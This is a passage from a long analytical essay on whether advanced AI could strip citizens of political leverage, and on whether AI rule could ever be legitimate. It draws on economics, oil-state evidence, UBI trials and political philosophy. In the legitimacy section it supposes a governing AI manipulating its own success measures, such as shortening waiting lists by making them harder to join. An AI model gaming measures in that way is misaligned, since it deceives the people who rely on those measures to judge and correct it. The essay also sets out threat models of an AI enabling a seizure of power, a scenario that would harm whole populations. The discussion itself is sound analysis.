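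Elections might continue throughout. Like the officials who stop questioning an AI's advice, politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Voters could still replace the politicians, but the new ones would consult the same systems. Kulveit and colleagues think people might be richer than today for some time while losing influence over the economy's direction. In their worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the country looks rich.

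*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases a similar argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor populations and bad government. A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its people, so it has less reason to make them productive. Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentives in a stronger form, because oil eventually runs out and still takes some people to extract.

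They apply this to the common reply that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. That preference protects jobs only if someone with money shares it. Parents may well want a human teacher, but the government would have less reason to fund the school, and parents without wages couldn't pay for it themselves.

Drago and Laine would also worry if taxes on AI companies came to provide as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. But Norway is a healthy democracy, so a high share can be a sign that a government has become less dependent on its people, but doesn't prove that it has stopped listening to them.

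*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. The scenarios depend on this assumption, because if progress stalled halfway, people would still have jobs to strike from and taxes to withhold. Even without a stall, a slow decline gives people time to act while they still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI companies would spend their growing wealth on lobbying, and that a country which held back would fall behind others. Both pressures are real, but nobody knows whether they would outweigh opposition from a public that could see its jobs disappearing.

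### One AI against every other institution

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, makes a faster version of the argument. He says superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy, in which the law limits what elected leaders can do. In his view, liberal democracy works because no single person can defeat everyone else, and superintelligence would let whoever controlled it do that.

Dickens gives the example of DARPA, the US military's research agency, building the first superintelligence and the head of the project deciding to take power. The president could send the army to seize the computers, but the AI could defeat the army. Congress could order DARPA to give up control, but could not enforce the order. Dickens concludes that democracy would survive only if the person in charge of the AI allowed it to, even if a democracy builds the AI first and the AI is aligned.

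He allows two exceptions. The AI might protect democracy, as Alexander's loyal military AIs would. Or AI might improve slowly and spread widely, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Dickens doubts the second will happen, because frontier systems need enormous computers and companies have little reason to share their systems. Sharing the systems would also make misuse easier.

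Dickens's conclusion follows if one AI system gets far ahead of every opponent before anyone reacts, but it is much less certain if several systems stay close together. One objection is that other people would notice what was coming. Officials could step in before the system was strong enough to resist them, and a rival company's AI might be nearly as capable. A weaker objection is that the scientists who built the atomic bomb didn't take over the United States. A bomb can't collect taxes or guard prisoners, so a scientist who stole one would still have needed thousands of people to obey him, while a superintelligence with robots might not.

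The result he describes is also a seizure of power rather than a handover. Gradual disempowerment could end in a handover, or in AI control that nobody chose. In both arguments, though, people lose their say because nobody needs their cooperation any more.

### Whether rights and ownership could protect people

Rights can outlast the bargain that produced them. Pensioners don't work or fight, yet no democracy has taken away their vote on those grounds. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory depends on rights lasting, since the vote works as a promise only if the elite can't take it back once the threat of revolution has passed. But they assume this permanence rather than derive it. They acknowledge that coups happen, and argue that excluding people becomes harder once those people have votes and parties.

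Excluding people is risky largely because they could respond with actions such as strikes or riots, and AI could reduce that risk. Pensioners are also protected partly by their children, who have economic leverage because they work and who expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, no group would have economic leverage to use on another's behalf. Courts and habits might still protect everyone's rights for a long time, since leaders rarely abolish an institution merely because it is no longer useful to them. Those rights would be safest if nobody with power had much to gain from ending them.

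The other common objection is that people could own the AI. Drago and Laine want companies to build AI that makes individuals more productive, and eventually to give people AI systems that answer to them personally. They compare this to the personal computer, which gave ordinary people an ability that only large organisations had before. Their other example is ancient warfare, where bronze weapons helped small elites dominate because bronze was scarce. Iron later let states arm a large share of the population, and inequality fell.

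Spreading ownership once doesn't keep it spread. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A law against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using the asset in an emergency.

Ownership also depends on enforcement. A person with a share in an AI company needs a court to order the company to pay and officials to carry out the order. If the company or an AI controlled the police, shareholders would get only what it chose to pay them. Widespread ownership therefore helps most while people still control the courts and the use of force.

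### Three views of a basic income

Some people think a basic income would make AI rule acceptable. On this view, people mostly want security and a decent life, and they value democracy because it tends to provide both. If an AI ran the economy well and paid everyone generously, they would have less to fear from it and less reason to object. Even if this view is right about what people would accept, it doesn't settle whether the AI would have a right to rule them.

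Kulveit and colleagues take the opposite view, that state payments could make people more dependent. Citizens now have leverage over their government because it needs their taxes. If it taxed AI companies instead and used the proceeds to pay citizens a UBI, this would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one, because citizens would rely on the government for money and it would no longer need their taxes.

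A third position is that a UBI can preserve people's independence if nobody can easily stop the payments. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed a national fund that would take 2.5% of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. Every adult would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares. Another option is a constitutional right to the income, which a simple majority couldn't repeal. In either case, people could criticise the government without worrying about losing the income.

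These positions differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about the kind of government. A payment may strengthen people who can vote out the government that provides it, but it may keep them quiet if they can't remove their ruler.

### What oil states show

Oil states are the closest existing case of governments that don't depend on their people's taxes. They give some support to the view that material security doesn't require political power. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality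 was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

Eibl and Hertog attribute much of this difference to fear, since rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt spent more on welfare. An unaccountable AI-run state would lose this reason to be generous if its surveillance and police removed the threat. An aligned AI might still pay people because it cared about their welfare, but they would depend on its values and could not pressure it if those values changed.

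Researchers disagree about whether oil also prevents democracy. Many studies found that autocracies with more oil were less likely to become democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding with data going back to 1800 and statistical models that allowed for lasting differences between countries. They found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they counted 45 as unaffected or better off.

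Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis and concluded that both sides were partly right. They point out that no country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

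Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo counted the 45 countries. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic, but countries without much oil made far more progress. Oil states therefore have to be compared with similar countries that have no oil, not only with their own past. The gap after 1980 remained when Andersen and Ross allowed for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year.

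A later review by Ross (2015) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Other researchers still attribute the pattern to the history of the Middle East and North Africa, and there are exceptions elsewhere. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that Guyana's huge oil discovery hasn't fundamentally changed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

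If Andersen and Ross are right, whether AI profits make a government independent of its people depends on who receives them. Profits that stayed with private companies wouldn't, though they would give those companies a great deal of influence over the government. If the state took most of the profits, for a UBI or any other purpose, it would be more like an oil state after 1980.

Their findings mostly concern autocracies that didn't become democratic, rather than democracies that collapsed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway, one of the latter, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. But AI might have a larger effect than oil, because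 Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, while a government with highly capable AI might not need people for any of these.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the best test of whether a shared asset can make payments secure. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue. The amendment bars politicians from spending the fund's principal. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the earnings, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

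For decades, politicians were afraid to cut the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Recipients could vote, and the dividend gave them a shared reason to do so. This is strong evidence against the claim that payments from the state always make people politically passive.

Then oil prices fell and the state ran short of money. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend, cutting it from around $2,050 to $1,022. Opponents sued, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution protected only the fund's principal. The legislature had to approve the dividend each year like other spending. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising much larger dividends. Dunleavy then proposed deep cuts to public services, partly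 to pay for the dividends, and faced a campaign to remove him from office. The legislature has argued about the size of the dividend almost every year since.

Alaska's experience supports only a narrower version of the third position. The state's constitution has protected the asset, but people's income from it has depended on each year's budget. A constitutional UBI would have to guarantee the payment itself and specify how it rises with prices and what happens to it in a recession.

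It's a limited test, though. A dividend of $1,000 or $2,000 a year doesn't replace a wage, and most adults in Alaska could get by without it. They could also vote against Walker, and the officials who obeyed the court were human. If an AI controlled payments that people needed to eat, and could ignore both courts and elections, a clause in the constitution would offer much less protection.

### What cash trials can and can't test

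The best evidence on a large monthly payment in the United States comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund. OpenResearch recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. It randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group.

Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and their colleagues reported in 2024 that people who received the larger payment were about 2 percentage points less likely to be working than the comparison group, and worked about 1.3 hours less per week. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent much of the extra time on leisure. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend, which is much smaller but permanent, had no clear effect on total employment, although more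 people worked part-time.

These results suggest that $1,000 a month wouldn't make most people stop working while jobs are available. They are less informative about an economy where AI has taken the jobs, because participants could add the payment to a wage and go back to full-time work when it ended. Few of them therefore had to rely on it as their only income for life.

The trial is also weak evidence about political dependence. A nonprofit made the payments, so participants had no reason to fear that voting against the government would cost them money. And 1,000 people were too few to change where Texas or Illinois got its tax revenue. No ethics board would approve a direct test of dependence, because researchers would have to pay a whole population for years, remove most of its other sources of income and then threaten to stop paying people who protested.

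Uruguay's temporary cash programme for poor households, which ran from 2005 to 2007, offers some indirect evidence. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared households just above and below the poverty-score cutoff for eligibility. Those that received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to support the government. They may have been grateful or thought the policy was good, rather than afraid to oppose the government. Still, a ruler who could buy that much support with a temporary payment might gain even more with a permanent one.

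Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), by contrast, argues that Social Security, the US public pension, helped turn older people into one of the most politically active groups in the country. It gave them free time, a steady income and a benefit that they voted to protect. Dependence on a state payment seems to make people more active when they can punish a politician who cuts it. The question that matters for AI rule is what happens when they can't, and the only real evidence on that comes from autocracies.

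### What $1,000 a month would cost, and who would control it

The United States has roughly 270 million adults and produces about $32 trillion a year. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, which is about 10% of output and more than 60% of what the federal government collected in fiscal year 2025. If higher taxes recovered the full $12,000 from the better-off half of adults, the net cost would be about 5% of output, all of which would go to the other half.

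AI could make this much easier to afford. If the economy doubled in size and the payment stayed the same after inflation, the full cost would be about 5% of the larger output. If AI companies' profits were 30% of today's output, a tax of about a third of those profits would pay for it. But $12,000 a year would be a poor replacement for most full-time wages. A payment three times as large would cost about 30% of today's output, and people who had lost their jobs would have good reason to want it.

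If private AI companies earned most of the country's income, a few companies would pay most of the taxes that elected politicians set. They could threaten to move abroad or build their next data centres elsewhere. Drago and Laine warn that a country which taxed AI to fund a UBI could fall behind those that didn't. The threat has limits, because a finished data centre is hard to move and companies want access to American customers. A tax agreement between countries would weaken it further. But a legislature that depended on five companies for most of its budget would find it hard to regulate them, even if every citizen wanted it to.

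State ownership would transfer the companies' leverage to whoever ran the state. As long as that was an elected government, people could vote against anyone who cut their payments, as Alaskans did. They would be in a much weaker position if an AI ran the state, because it would produce the income, decide how to divide it and send out the money. Dismissing the AI would put their income at risk, even if it never threatened them, because nobody else would know how to keep the payments going.

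Dismissing the governing AI would be less risky if a separate institution held the assets and made the payments. That institution would need its own staff, its own copy of the payment records and enough savings to keep paying for perhaps a year while people set up a new government. It would also have to run on computers that the governing AI couldn't switch off. This would cost more than letting one system do everything, and it would look like a waste of money during a decade of good government. Voters would therefore need to set it up before they handed over anything else.

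## Whether rule by an AI could be legitimate

A separate fund could keep paying people after they dismissed a governing AI, but it wouldn't settle whether the AI had any right to govern them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on the political philosophy about it. People can easily confuse the right to rule with the public's belief in that right. A government may have either without the other, and surveys about AI leaders can measure only the belief.

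Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance doesn't guarantee that people will believe a government has the right to rule. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should decide what everyone sees. Abiri thinks even a "perfectly benevolent AI" could meet the same reaction. Belief matters in practice because a government that people reject has to use force or give way, but it can't establish the right to rule. An AI that controlled the news might convince everybody that it should govern, and their agreement would mostly be evidence of how persuasive it was.

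### Results and procedure

Philosophers also disagree about where the right to rule comes from. Instrumentalists base it on results, such as keeping people safe and prosperous. Proceduralists base it on how a government makes decisions, for instance whether everyone has an equal vote and can hear the reasons for a law. An AI could keep people very safe and prosperous and still meet none of the proceduralists' requirements.

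In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher rejects both the view that legitimacy depends only on results and the view that it depends only on procedure. The first would let a court treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and the second would make a respectful process legitimate even if it clearly led to bad decisions. He prefers a mixed view, in which better results can make up for a worse procedure, and vice versa. This allows for AI rule in principle, but someone would have to say how good the results must be to make up for citizens losing their vote.

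### The case for an AI ruler

The most promising philosophical basis for AI rule is the service conception, a general account of authority that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. Suppose a farmer has good reason not to poison her neighbours' well but doesn't know which pesticides reach the groundwater. A regulator knows, and publishes a list of banned ones. The farmer does better by following the list than by guessing, even if she doesn't understand the chemistry. She also shouldn't weigh the list against her own opinion, because her own errors could then lead her to use a harmful pesticide.

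This argument doesn't require the regulator to be human. If an AI knew best how to protect wells, fund hospitals and avoid wars, people would have the same kind of reason to follow it on those subjects. But Raz judged authority person by person and subject by subject, so a chemist who knows more than the regulator may have no duty to follow the list. He also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing whom to marry is one example, and much of the dispute over AI rule is about whether choosing a country's laws is another.

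In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) argues for government by AI. His premise is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values and carry out the ones that are best by that standard. He argues that AI may become better than people at finding and enacting these policies in areas such as science and the economy, though he doesn't claim it can do so yet. To set the technical questions aside, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes in goals and limits and returns policies. The box has outperformed human experts in rigorous tests, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

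Sætra mostly answers objections by comparing rule by AI with existing governments. He says that people who think citizens need to take part in politics have to explain why so few do so now. Those who wouldn't trust machines with moral decisions also have to explain why they accept software that helps decide who gets bail. Politicians already take advice from economists whose reasoning they don't fully understand, and judge it by its results. If something goes wrong, a human council supervising the AI or the company that made it could be held responsible. He also thinks more people might be able to take part if politics dealt only with basic values.

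He calls the defence shallow partly because it leaves out several objections, including bias and the loss of freedom. It also requires people to keep control of society's goals, monitor the AI and have a backup in case it fails or they want to use it less. He is therefore defending something much closer to delegation that people can revoke than to a handover. He isn't campaigning for it. A University of Oslo page on his work presents the argument as a challenge to people who value democracy to find stronger defences of democracy, and in Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra* he advises against going "all out" for technocracy.

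Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, is less cautious. He sees the state as a service provider, so he finds no reason to exempt even the president from automation. He thinks people resist AI rule because they see the state as the expression of a nation, which one of its own members ought to lead. He asks readers to imagine a ballot with four well-known politicians and an AI that is smarter than all of them, can't lie and shares more of the reader's opinions. He infers from white Americans' votes for Barack Obama that those voters wanted good judgement more than a president who looked like them, and the AI in his example has better judgement by assumption. He adds that refusing AI rule also has victims, the people whom better leaders would have saved.

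The example is persuasive partly because it includes an election. Voters would elect the AI for a fixed term and could remove it at the next election, so much of its right to govern would come from them and not from its abilities. The comparison with a service is weaker for a ruler that nobody can dismiss. If robots collect the rubbish badly, residents can complain to the council, which can hire someone else. But a state decides what counts as good service, and it can jail people who refuse to pay.

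### Danaher's objection to opaque government

Some people object to government software because it collects their data in secret. Danaher is more interested in its opacity, meaning that people can't follow how it reaches its decisions. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in making it and can understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. It therefore threatens legitimacy even if no machine ever seizes power.

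Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an example. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know the system is meant to save space and fill orders faster, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher thinks that as more useful systems are added, public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way.

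He thinks citizens need to know more about a system than its general purpose. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, for example, people need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, because otherwise the state is coercing them without respecting them as equals. They don't need to understand every detail, but he still expects this to be very hard. Companies and agencies keep their systems secret, programmers often can't explain what machine learning has produced, and each program works together with many others. He also admits that algorithms could catch more tax evaders and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, so he doubts that people should simply resist them.

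In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper from the London School of Economics, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to something else, such as a violation of people's rights or of what the government owes them. Nobody is wronged by a traffic light just because its timing is hard to understand. But a woman whose benefits stop without explanation has a real complaint, because she can't appeal against a reason she doesn't know. Volkov then argues that algorithms don't seem to have obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human governments apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics need a new basis for calling algocracy illegitimate, which is a weaker claim than saying that it is legitimate.

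Volkov is persuasive about why opacity matters, but officials could use his point about obligations to avoid explaining decisions. A minister who owes people reasons still owes them after installing a program that has no duties, because the minister chose to install it and could switch it off. Volkov's argument is stronger after a complete handover, when nobody can switch the program off. But the people who agreed to the handover would have ended everyone else's claim to an explanation, including the claims of children too young to vote, and they would have needed a right to do that.

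### Whether people could judge the results

An AI far more capable than people would make these problems worse. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. COMPAS, a program some US judges use to assess whether an offender will commit another crime, is opaque because its developer treats it as a trade secret, but a court or a new law could in principle force the developer to disclose how it works. People could not understand incomprehensible reasoning even if they could see all of it. Rost expects a superintelligence to reason this way, because it would lose its advantage if it used only reasoning that people could follow.

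That doesn't quite follow, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Similarly, an AI might discover a tax reform that no economist had thought of and then explain it in two pages. A reform is harder to check than a puzzle, though, because most of its effects come later.

People who can't follow an AI's reasoning might still trust it because of its record, much as Raz's farmer can trust a regulator that has been right before. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, and considers good results the strongest argument for AI rule. But a governing AI would change so much that nobody could be sure what would have happened without it. It would also understand the measures of its success well enough to influence them. If people judged it by hospital waiting lists, it could shorten the lists by making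 them harder to join. Citizens would need to know whether the measures still reflected what they cared about, and only the AI might be able to tell them.

Rost considers an AI with a limited constitutional mandate, which people can override and must periodically renew. He assumes that the AI is aligned and still finds that it fails four of his six standards. Better design might solve two of these problems by keeping the mandate from growing and removing the danger of relying on a single system. The other two are that citizens can't follow the AI's reasons and can't effectively contest its power, and he thinks solving them would need new political theory.

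Rost took his standards from democratic thought, so a negative verdict was always likely. He answers that the standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, largely meet the standard for accountability. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions. His answer won't persuade someone who thinks only outcomes matter, because that person never accepted the standards.

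### Why knowing more may not give a right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund agrees with supporters of expert rule that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. He denies that this gives those people a right to power, and calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but she can't operate without his consent.

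Governments can't ask each citizen to consent to each law, so Estlund requires only that the system that makes the laws be justifiable to every reasonable point of view. Expert rule fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even if graduates knew more about politics than other voters, they might share biases that nobody had yet identified.

An AI changes part of this argument because it belongs to no social class, and after forty years of excellent government it might be unreasonable to doubt its competence. Similarly, the political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by wise "guardians" partly because no group of people knows enough, but Rost argues that a superintelligence might. Sætra concedes, however, that the values of an AI's makers and their pursuit of profit can influence what it does. Its competence would also do little to settle whose interests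 it should put first when they conflict, and people could reasonably disagree about that for as long as it governed.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases the case for democracy on equality. He argues that because people disagree about justice and tend to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves, institutions must treat people as equals in a way that people can see. Giving everyone one vote is a way of doing this. A superintelligence might weigh everyone's interests equally, but citizens would struggle to confirm that it did.

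Sætra argues that AI rule could make people more equal than they are in any democracy, because everyone would be equally free to debate society's goals and equally excluded from making policy. The argument has some merit, since wealthy donors have far more influence over today's politicians than cleaners do. Auditors could also test whether an AI ignored wealth by giving it pairs of cases that differed only in wealth. But people can be equal to one another without having a say in how they are governed, as prisoners in a well-run jail are. Christiano wants people to have an equal say over the society they share.

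His theory also limits what a majority may do. Democratic decisions have authority because everyone had an equal say, so a majority that takes the vote away from some citizens undermines its own authority. By the same reasoning, a referendum couldn't legitimately make AI rule permanent, because it would take the vote away from everybody who came later.

### Domination by a benevolent ruler

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to rule by an AI even if it never treated anyone badly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while his master allows it. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a ruler dominates people if it can interfere in their lives in ways they cannot control. A benevolent AI with unchecked power would be in the position of the kind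 master. People can replace an official who dominates them or reduce his powers, but Rost points out that these remedies work less well when the domination comes from a gap in ability.

One reply from supporters of AI rule is that a master is a threat because he can change his mind and harm people, whereas engineers might build an AI that lacked the power to do so. Rost mentions strong built-in limits of this sort as a possible basis for a new theory. But somebody has to set the limits, and if citizens can't change them later, they live under the choices of whoever set them.

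The other reply is that only someone with a will can dominate people. A drought can ruin a farmer without dominating her. If an AI has no will, it might count as part of the environment, like the drought. In that case, whoever could retrain it would dominate everybody else. If nobody could retrain it, it's unclear under Pettit's theory whether anyone would be dominated, although people who had to obey laws they couldn't change would hardly feel free.

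In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor Michael Livermore describes a more practical check on power. Liberal democracies depend on officials who argue with their superiors and delay orders they think are wrong, whereas an algorithm obeys at once. He reserves the word "algocracy" for software that supports human institutions, and uses "algoarchy" for a system that has removed this resistance. Employing people to click "approve" wouldn't restore it, because they would have nobody to argue with. But officials can delay good laws as easily as bad ones. An aligned AI might also refuse a tyrant's orders, as Alexander hopes his military AIs would, but then citizens would depend on its judgement about who is a tyrant.

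### Whether an algorithm can settle conflicts of values

Sætra's proposal depends on people setting goals and the AI choosing policies, but that division is hard to maintain. Suppose people tell an AI to improve their lives, and it finds two possible budgets. One would add $3,000 a year to the average household's income. The other would add $1,000 a year and six months to the average life. More accurate forecasts can't show which budget is better, because that depends on how much income six months of life is worth, and if the AI decides that, it is setting goals.

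Livermore thinks it may be defensible to rely on software for public procurement, as Albania has announced it will, but he finds the same problem there. An official who gives a contract to a relative is corrupt, but one who gives contracts to businesses in a new immigrant community may be helping that community join the country's political life. Software that looked only at price and quality would treat both as favouritism.

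An AI might learn people's values from the people themselves. Sætra points to WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped to design an algorithm for delivering donated food. Deliveries became more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer. But even perfect knowledge of what everyone wants doesn't always produce an answer. Imagine three groups of equal size that rank three ways to spend a budget surplus:

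| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospitals | Schools | Tax cuts |
| B | Schools | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| C | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Schools |

Two groups out of three prefer hospitals to schools, two prefer schools to tax cuts, and two prefer tax cuts to hospitals. Whatever the AI chooses, a majority would rather have something else. It could use another rule, such as helping the poorest group first, but choosing that rule is also a political decision.

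Parliaments face the same problem, so the example doesn't show that people are better at resolving it. An algorithm can pick one of the three, but it can't calculate a reason for the groups that wanted something else to accept its choice. A parliament can tell them that they had a vote and can try again next year.

### Amodei's comparison with autocracy

Amodei combines several of these objections in a November 2026 statement quoted by NDTV Profit. He says supporters of autocracy have claimed since Greek and Roman times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He would rather use AI to help citizens find common ground and leave the decisions to them.

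If self-government is valuable in itself, he is right that the argument carries over. Christiano and Pettit would object to an unelected AI for much the same reasons they would object to an unelected king. But many people oppose autocracy because dictators enrich themselves, punish critics and surround themselves with flatterers, and an aligned AI might do none of this. Someone who dislikes dictators only because they govern badly would still have to ask whether an AI would govern well. "Never" is also a strong word, since many democracies give their leaders emergency powers in wartime, though usually with a time limit.

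### A budget that nobody can follow

An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. A country of 10 million households lets an AI write its national budget. The next year, 9.8 million households are better off, and the typical income rises by 4%. The other 200,000 are worse off, mostly because the budget closes the only hospital in a remote region. The budget contains 40,000 connected rules on taxes and spending. Anyone can read a rule, but nobody can explain why the combination works.

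Even an instrumentalist would need to know whether the budget caused the improvement. The AI estimates that incomes would have risen by only 1% without it. If independent economists can't check that figure, the 4% rise is weak evidence that the budget helped. The country could randomly choose some regions to keep a budget written by people, and compare them with the rest for several years. The AI's budget would still affect trade and migration in the regions without it, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would provide evidence that didn't come from the AI.

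If the evidence is good but voters can't reject the budget, Estlund, Christiano and Pettit would all deny that the arrangement is legitimate, and Sætra's own conditions would rule it out too. Raz's theory might allow it, unless people should decide budgets for themselves. Supporters could also argue that if the AI's hospitals saved 3,000 lives a year, opponents would have to explain why the right to reject a good budget mattered more than those lives.

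One reason to keep the right to vote an AI out is that people need it most in a year when the budget is bad. Suppose the AI normally adds 3% to national income, but each year there is a 1% chance that it goes badly wrong and halves income until someone stops it. If voters can stop it after a year, the expected loss is about 0.5% of income a year, well below the gain. If they can't, the chance that it has already gone wrong grows every year, and by the sixth year the expected loss is larger than the expected gain. An instrumentalist therefore also has a reason to want a vote, as long as voters would notice the failure. If the yearly risk were one in 100,000, the expected loss would take nearly 6,000 years to overtake the gain, so the argument depends heavily on how sure people can be that the AI is safe.

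Now suppose that voters can reject the AI's budget in a yearly referendum. Most of the procedural objections become much weaker, because citizens have equal votes and can control the AI, which is a large part of what Christiano and Pettit ask for. Danaher's requirement is only half met, because people can take part but can't understand what they are voting on. Few voters read national budgets today either, but opposition parties employ people who read them and tell voters what is wrong. If the opposition couldn't follow the AI's budget, it could tell voters little beyond the fact that it didn't trust the budget.

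The referendum also has to offer a real alternative. If a "no" vote keeps last year's budget in force, and the AI wrote that one too, voters can only choose between two budgets that nobody understands. The country would have to keep paying people to write a complete budget of their own each year, even if voters nearly always rejected it.

None of this helps the 200,000 households that lost their hospital. They would lose the referendum, because the households that gained outnumber them 49 to 1. They could lose a vote in an ordinary democracy too, but a minister would have to give a reason for closing the hospital. She might say that too few women gave birth there for the staff to keep up their skills, and local people could answer with their own figures. Volkov's account explains why opacity matters here. The households that gained can judge the budget by its results, but those that lost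 can't challenge the decision without knowing the reason for it.

They wouldn't have to understand all 40,000 rules. Abiri suggests that when a full explanation isn't feasible, authorities could send people short letters in plain language and let an impartial reviewer correct both the decision and the rule behind it. A letter about a hospital closure might state how much it saves, what the money pays for instead and how many patients would have kept the hospital open. For such letters to be honest, the AI would have to avoid any measure it couldn't explain to the people who lost by it, so the country would give up some of the 4%.

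## Earlier transfers of power to experts and machines

Many democracies let unelected experts at central banks set interest rates, which is the best precedent for a government deliberately limiting its own power. No country has let an AI write its budget, but Chile and the Soviet Union tried to use computers to manage their economies. Those projects look more like AI government than central banks do, but they transferred much less power.

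### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

When a central bank lowers interest rates, people and firms borrow and spend more. Firms hire more workers, but prices also rise faster. Bodea and Garriga (2024) point out in *Central banks face threats to their independence* that politicians can use control of interest rates to boost the economy around an election and leave the problems for later.

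The trick stops working once people expect it. Suppose unions expect 2% inflation and accept a 2% pay rise. If the government lets prices rise by 5%, labour becomes cheaper for firms, and they hire more people just before the election. Next time, the unions ask for 5%. Keeping inflation at 2% would now make labour expensive and lead firms to cut jobs, so the government allows 5% again, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this as a problem of time inconsistency. A government may sincerely promise low inflation, but it has a reason to break the promise once people have relied on it.

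Robert Barro and David Gordon turned the idea into a model in 1983. In a simple version, the government tries to minimise

π²/2 − b × (π − e)

where π is inflation, e is the inflation people expect, and b is how much the government values the jobs that surprise inflation creates. Whatever people expect, its best choice is π = b. If b is 5, it chooses 5% inflation. People can work this out, so they expect 5% too, the surprise disappears, and the government is left with a cost of 12.5. If it could bind itself to zero inflation and people believed it, the cost would be zero.

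In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who worries more about inflation than the government does. If her b is 1, inflation is 1% and the loss is only 0.5 by the government's own standard. The government therefore gets more of what it wants by delegating the decision to someone with slightly different goals. Rogoff also warned against a banker who cares only about inflation, because she would respond badly to a shock such as a sudden rise in oil prices.

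This works if the banker is free of the minister's temptation, even if she knows no more than the minister does. The argument could therefore justify giving control of interest rates to an AI that was no better at economics than people are, as long as ministers couldn't pressure it.

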